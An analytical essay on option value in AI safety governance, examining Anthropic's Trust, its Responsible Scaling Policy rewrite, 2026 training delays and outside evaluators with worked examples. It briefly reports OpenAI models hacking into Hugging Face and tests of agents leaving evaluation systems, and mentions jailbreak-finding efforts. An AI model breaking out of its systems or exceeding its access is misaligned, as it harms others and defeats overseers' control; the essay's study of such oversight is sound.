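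In general, adopting now is worth 10 − 20q, and testing first is worth 7 − 10q. The last column of the table compares testing first with either adopting now or doing nothing, whichever is worth more.

| Chance of harm | Adopt now | Test first and follow the result | Value of the test before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 30% | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 3 |
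| 60% | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | −8 | −2 | 0 |

At a 60% chance of harm, the funder would reject the measure if she had to decide at once, but testing it first is worth 1 unit. At 10%, an unfavourable result would raise the chance of harm only to 31%, so she should adopt the measure whatever the result, and the test is a waste. The test is worth most at 50%, and it is worth more than it costs anywhere between 30% and 70%. Karnofsky's odds of 51/49 are near the middle of that range. At those odds, adopting now is worth 0.2 units and testing first is worth 2.1.

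A test is also more useful when the possible harm is larger than the possible benefit. If the harmful outcome is worth −20 instead of −10 and q is 40%, adopting now is worth −2 and testing first is worth 2.2.

Delay reduces these gains. If the measure loses a quarter of its value while the funder tests it, then at 40% testing first is worth 2, the same as adopting now. If it loses more than that, she should adopt it at once. At 60%, testing first is still worthwhile if the measure loses up to half its value, because her alternative is to do nothing.

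If she can undo a measure, she can test it by using it. Suppose a measure does 1 unit of good or harm a year for ten years, and after the first year she can tell which with 80% accuracy. With a 60% chance of harm, the first year does 0.2 units of net harm on average, but the remaining nine do 1.8 units of net good, because she will usually stop a harmful measure. The trial is worth 1.6 units, while the same measure made permanent is worth −2.

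### A trust that stockholders can overrule

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an example of the unusual governance that Karnofsky discussed. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. They select and remove some of the company's board members, and the number they can choose grows to a majority.

The Trust is easier to undo than this suggests. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises over time, as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful. The company regards the Trust as a "modest experiment", and Karnofsky also sees it as an ongoing experiment.

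Option value favors starting with a structure that is easier to change and making it firmer later. But the option belongs to the stockholders, who may not use it as a safety funder would. Suppose a structure has a 40% chance of doing harm and is worth 2 units if nobody can remove it. If stockholders would remove half of the harmful structures and a fifth of the good ones, giving them the power to remove it raises its value to 2.8. If they would instead remove a fifth of the harmful structures and half of the good ones, because safety costs them money, its value falls to −0.2.

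Fortune (2026) called the investors' power a "kill switch" when Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in June 2026. The company listed on 19 November, and its value reached $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors who paid such prices have a strong reason to object to expensive caution. They may still not overrule the Trust, and doing so is getting harder because the majority required is rising.

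Learning whether the Trust works also takes a long time, because the Trust matters most when safety and profit conflict sharply. If such a conflict has a 10% chance of arising each year, there is a 59% chance that none will arise in five years. People would then know that the Trust had caused no obvious trouble, but not whether it would help in a crisis.

### What Anthropic learned from its Scaling Policy

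Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has produced more evidence. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with Christiano and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. In the first version, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind.

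Karnofsky says that he and METR never meant for a company to stop alone regardless of what its competitors did. METR's original materials included an escape clause for a company whose rivals were going ahead with equally capable and unprotected models. He hoped the policies would push companies to develop safeguards and give regulators a prototype to work from. He also wanted companies to publish a first version of their policies and then improve it, as they do with products.

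Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy had led it to build better classifiers, which detect and block dangerous content. It also reported that it had brought a stricter set of safeguards into use in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original announcement. Karnofsky hopes trials will produce practical results like these.

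Other parts had worked less well. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a capability threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. In terms of the example above, a test like this has lower accuracy and a longer delay, and either can be enough to make it not worth running.

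The rewrite dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic said it would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company now publishes nonbinding safety goals, which it grades publicly, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

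Another argument for the change is about incentives. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. An organisation that dislikes the consequences of a result may explain it away. In the example with q at 40%, if the company ignores half of all unfavourable results, testing first is worth 2 units, no more than adopting the measure at once. Softer consequences make honest reporting easier, but they also make a bad result less likely to change what the company does.

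In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had abandoned commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. In a follow-up, thezvi interpreted the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, and wrote that many people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. Karnofsky, who advocated the changes but had not worked at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, had said in 2025 that he was surprised when people saw revisions of such policies as a betrayal. Even if a company reserves the right to change a policy, it can lose trust by doing so, and that trust is hard to regain.

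Some measures also work only because they are hard to undo. If a company promises to pause, its rivals and employees may act on the promise only if they believe the company will keep it. Suppose a revocable pledge has half the effect of a permanent one, whether good or bad. At a 40% chance of harm, testing the revocable pledge is worth 1 unit and making the permanent one at once is worth 2. Karnofsky's preference for measures that companies can revise suits technical safeguards better than promises.

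### What a trial can miss

A test is useful only if it bears on the measure's total effect, but a trial usually shows only the early effects. Suppose the early and long-run effects are either both good or both bad in five cases out of six. A test that is 80% accurate about the early effects is then only 70% accurate about the long-run effects. If q is 40%, this loss of accuracy removes the whole advantage of testing first.

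In February 2026, Anthropic set a safety goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. By January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company compared its system with reward programmes that ran between April and September 2026, and completed the goal in October. A comparison like this can show whether a method finds more jailbreaks, but not whether better safeguards lead companies to deploy dangerous systems sooner.

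A small trial can also miss a measure's benefits. Karnofsky imagines ten companies with equally capable models. If one of them makes its model impossible to steal, a hostile government can steal another company's, so the protection brings little benefit until all ten have it. A trial at one company would make the measure look almost useless. With protection against sabotage, each company that has it adds a reliable source of AI even if the others remain vulnerable, so a trial at one company would be a much better guide to the value of wider adoption.

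Other effects are hard to measure on any scale. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example encourages other companies both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If those practices are inadequate, the example does more harm than good. Anthropic could see within months that other companies had adopted similar safety frameworks, but it would be much harder to measure how much its example had sped up their AI development.

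The undiscovered harms that DiGiovanni mentions in *Quotes* are a further problem, because no trial can establish how often one-year results match effects over the whole future. A funder who cares only about the next few decades can at least look at how earlier safety measures turned out after ten or twenty years, although AI may differ too much from those cases for a reliable comparison.

### When waiting is irreversible

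The opportunity to adopt a measure may disappear during the test. In the example with q at 40%, a 25% chance of losing the opportunity is equivalent to losing a quarter of the measure's value, so the funder should stop testing and act if the chance is higher than that. This is the best argument for Karnofsky's earlier view. Founders can write an unusual structure into a company's rules while it has few investors. Once it has sold shares to the public, persuading stockholders to give up control would probably be much harder.

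A trial can become permanent. Staff may build their work around a temporary rule, or officials may defend a pilot scheme because they created it. Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of doing harm. A trial is then worth running only if there is less than a 25% chance that it will become permanent regardless of the result.

Economists have studied the related question of how fast society should adopt AI while still learning about its harms. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster, after which some industries may be unable to go back to the old technology. Gradual adoption is best in the model because it limits people's exposure while they learn about the risk. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it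 more slowly.

Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), because he assumes that regulators learn from real-world use. Slow adoption then means slow learning, so his model generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. In the earlier example, if the trial is so small that it gives the right answer only 60% of the time, testing first is worth 1 unit, while adopting the measure now is worth 2.

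The right speed therefore depends on whether people learn mainly from time or from use. As in Gans's model, Anthropic learned from use when it put its stricter safeguards into practice and found that they were feasible. His argument is much weaker for an AI model that might help someone start a pandemic, because people would learn about the harm from deaths, which cannot be reversed.

### Options left to a future government

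Wiblin suggested preparing both policies that would concentrate control over AI and policies that would spread it, so that people could choose later based on which danger seemed greater. Karnofsky replied that option value is "kind of a bad concept" in policy, because giving a power to an unknown future government is not neutral.

His objection is correct about the arithmetic. An option that a funder holds is worth at least zero before she pays for it, since she can leave it unused, but a power that someone else holds can have negative value. Suppose a law lets the government halt AI training, and there is a 50% chance that it ever will. If a halt has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units and a 40% chance of being worth −10, the power is worth 1 unit. If the government is less careful and the chance that a halt is beneficial falls to 45%, the power is worth −0.5 units.

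Withholding the power also carries a risk, because the government may then be unable to stop a dangerous system. The objection is therefore a reason to estimate how officials would use a power and to limit how they could misuse it, but not a reason to refuse every such law. For example, the principles for legislation that Dario Amodei published in November 2026 would let authorities block the training or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants authorities to follow clear procedures in doing so. Such procedures may prevent some abuse, although a future government could change the law.

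### The pauses and evaluators of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presented this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

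The delay is easy to end, and it can change the decision it is meant to inform. Anthropic says it will postpone training again if security and safety have not improved enough by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Diario TI also reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Such work can produce results within weeks, but those results concern the company's safeguards and do not show whether the world is better off in the long run when Anthropic slows down.

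That depends partly on its competitors. Karnofsky argued in 2025 that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, risk might hardly fall, and the company could lose the influence that comes with being at the frontier. His wife co-founded Anthropic and has a large stake in it, and he says people should not simply trust him. A six-week delay is too short to cause most of that harm, but the company could permanently lose its lead if it delays repeatedly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as calling a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

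OpenAI temporarily paused some of its training in 2026 after its models hacked into the AI start-up Hugging Face. A pause like this keeps options open only if someone uses it to learn something that could change what happens next. For instance, OpenAI could test whether new controls stop its AI agents from leaving the systems it evaluates them in. If it would resume training on the same date regardless of the results, the only benefit of the pause would be the extra time. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, which suggests that unfavourable findings can affect at least some of its decisions.

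Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it trains its most capable models. During it, staff may use a new model for safety and security research, but not to improve the next generation. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension, for models much more capable than earlier ones. The length matters if faults take time to appear. If a serious fault took 30 days to find on average, with the same chance of discovery each day, researchers would find it within 14 days 37% of the time, within 60 days 86% of the time, and within 90 days 95% of the time.

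Outside evaluators could make such findings harder to ignore. Amodei's September essay proposed that companies let evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic pledged to do so. His November proposals would give these evaluators access similar to an employee's, under a system modelled on bank supervision. They could check whether a company carries out its safety measures and whether it explains away bad results. If q is 40%, as in the example, their work is worth its cost only if the company acts on more than half of their warnings.

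A company can end a voluntary arrangement when the evaluators become inconvenient. Anthropic has limited its own control over a related form of scrutiny. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. Giving an authority the power to act on the evaluators' warnings would make them harder to dismiss, but it would also give a future government the kind of option that Karnofsky distrusts.
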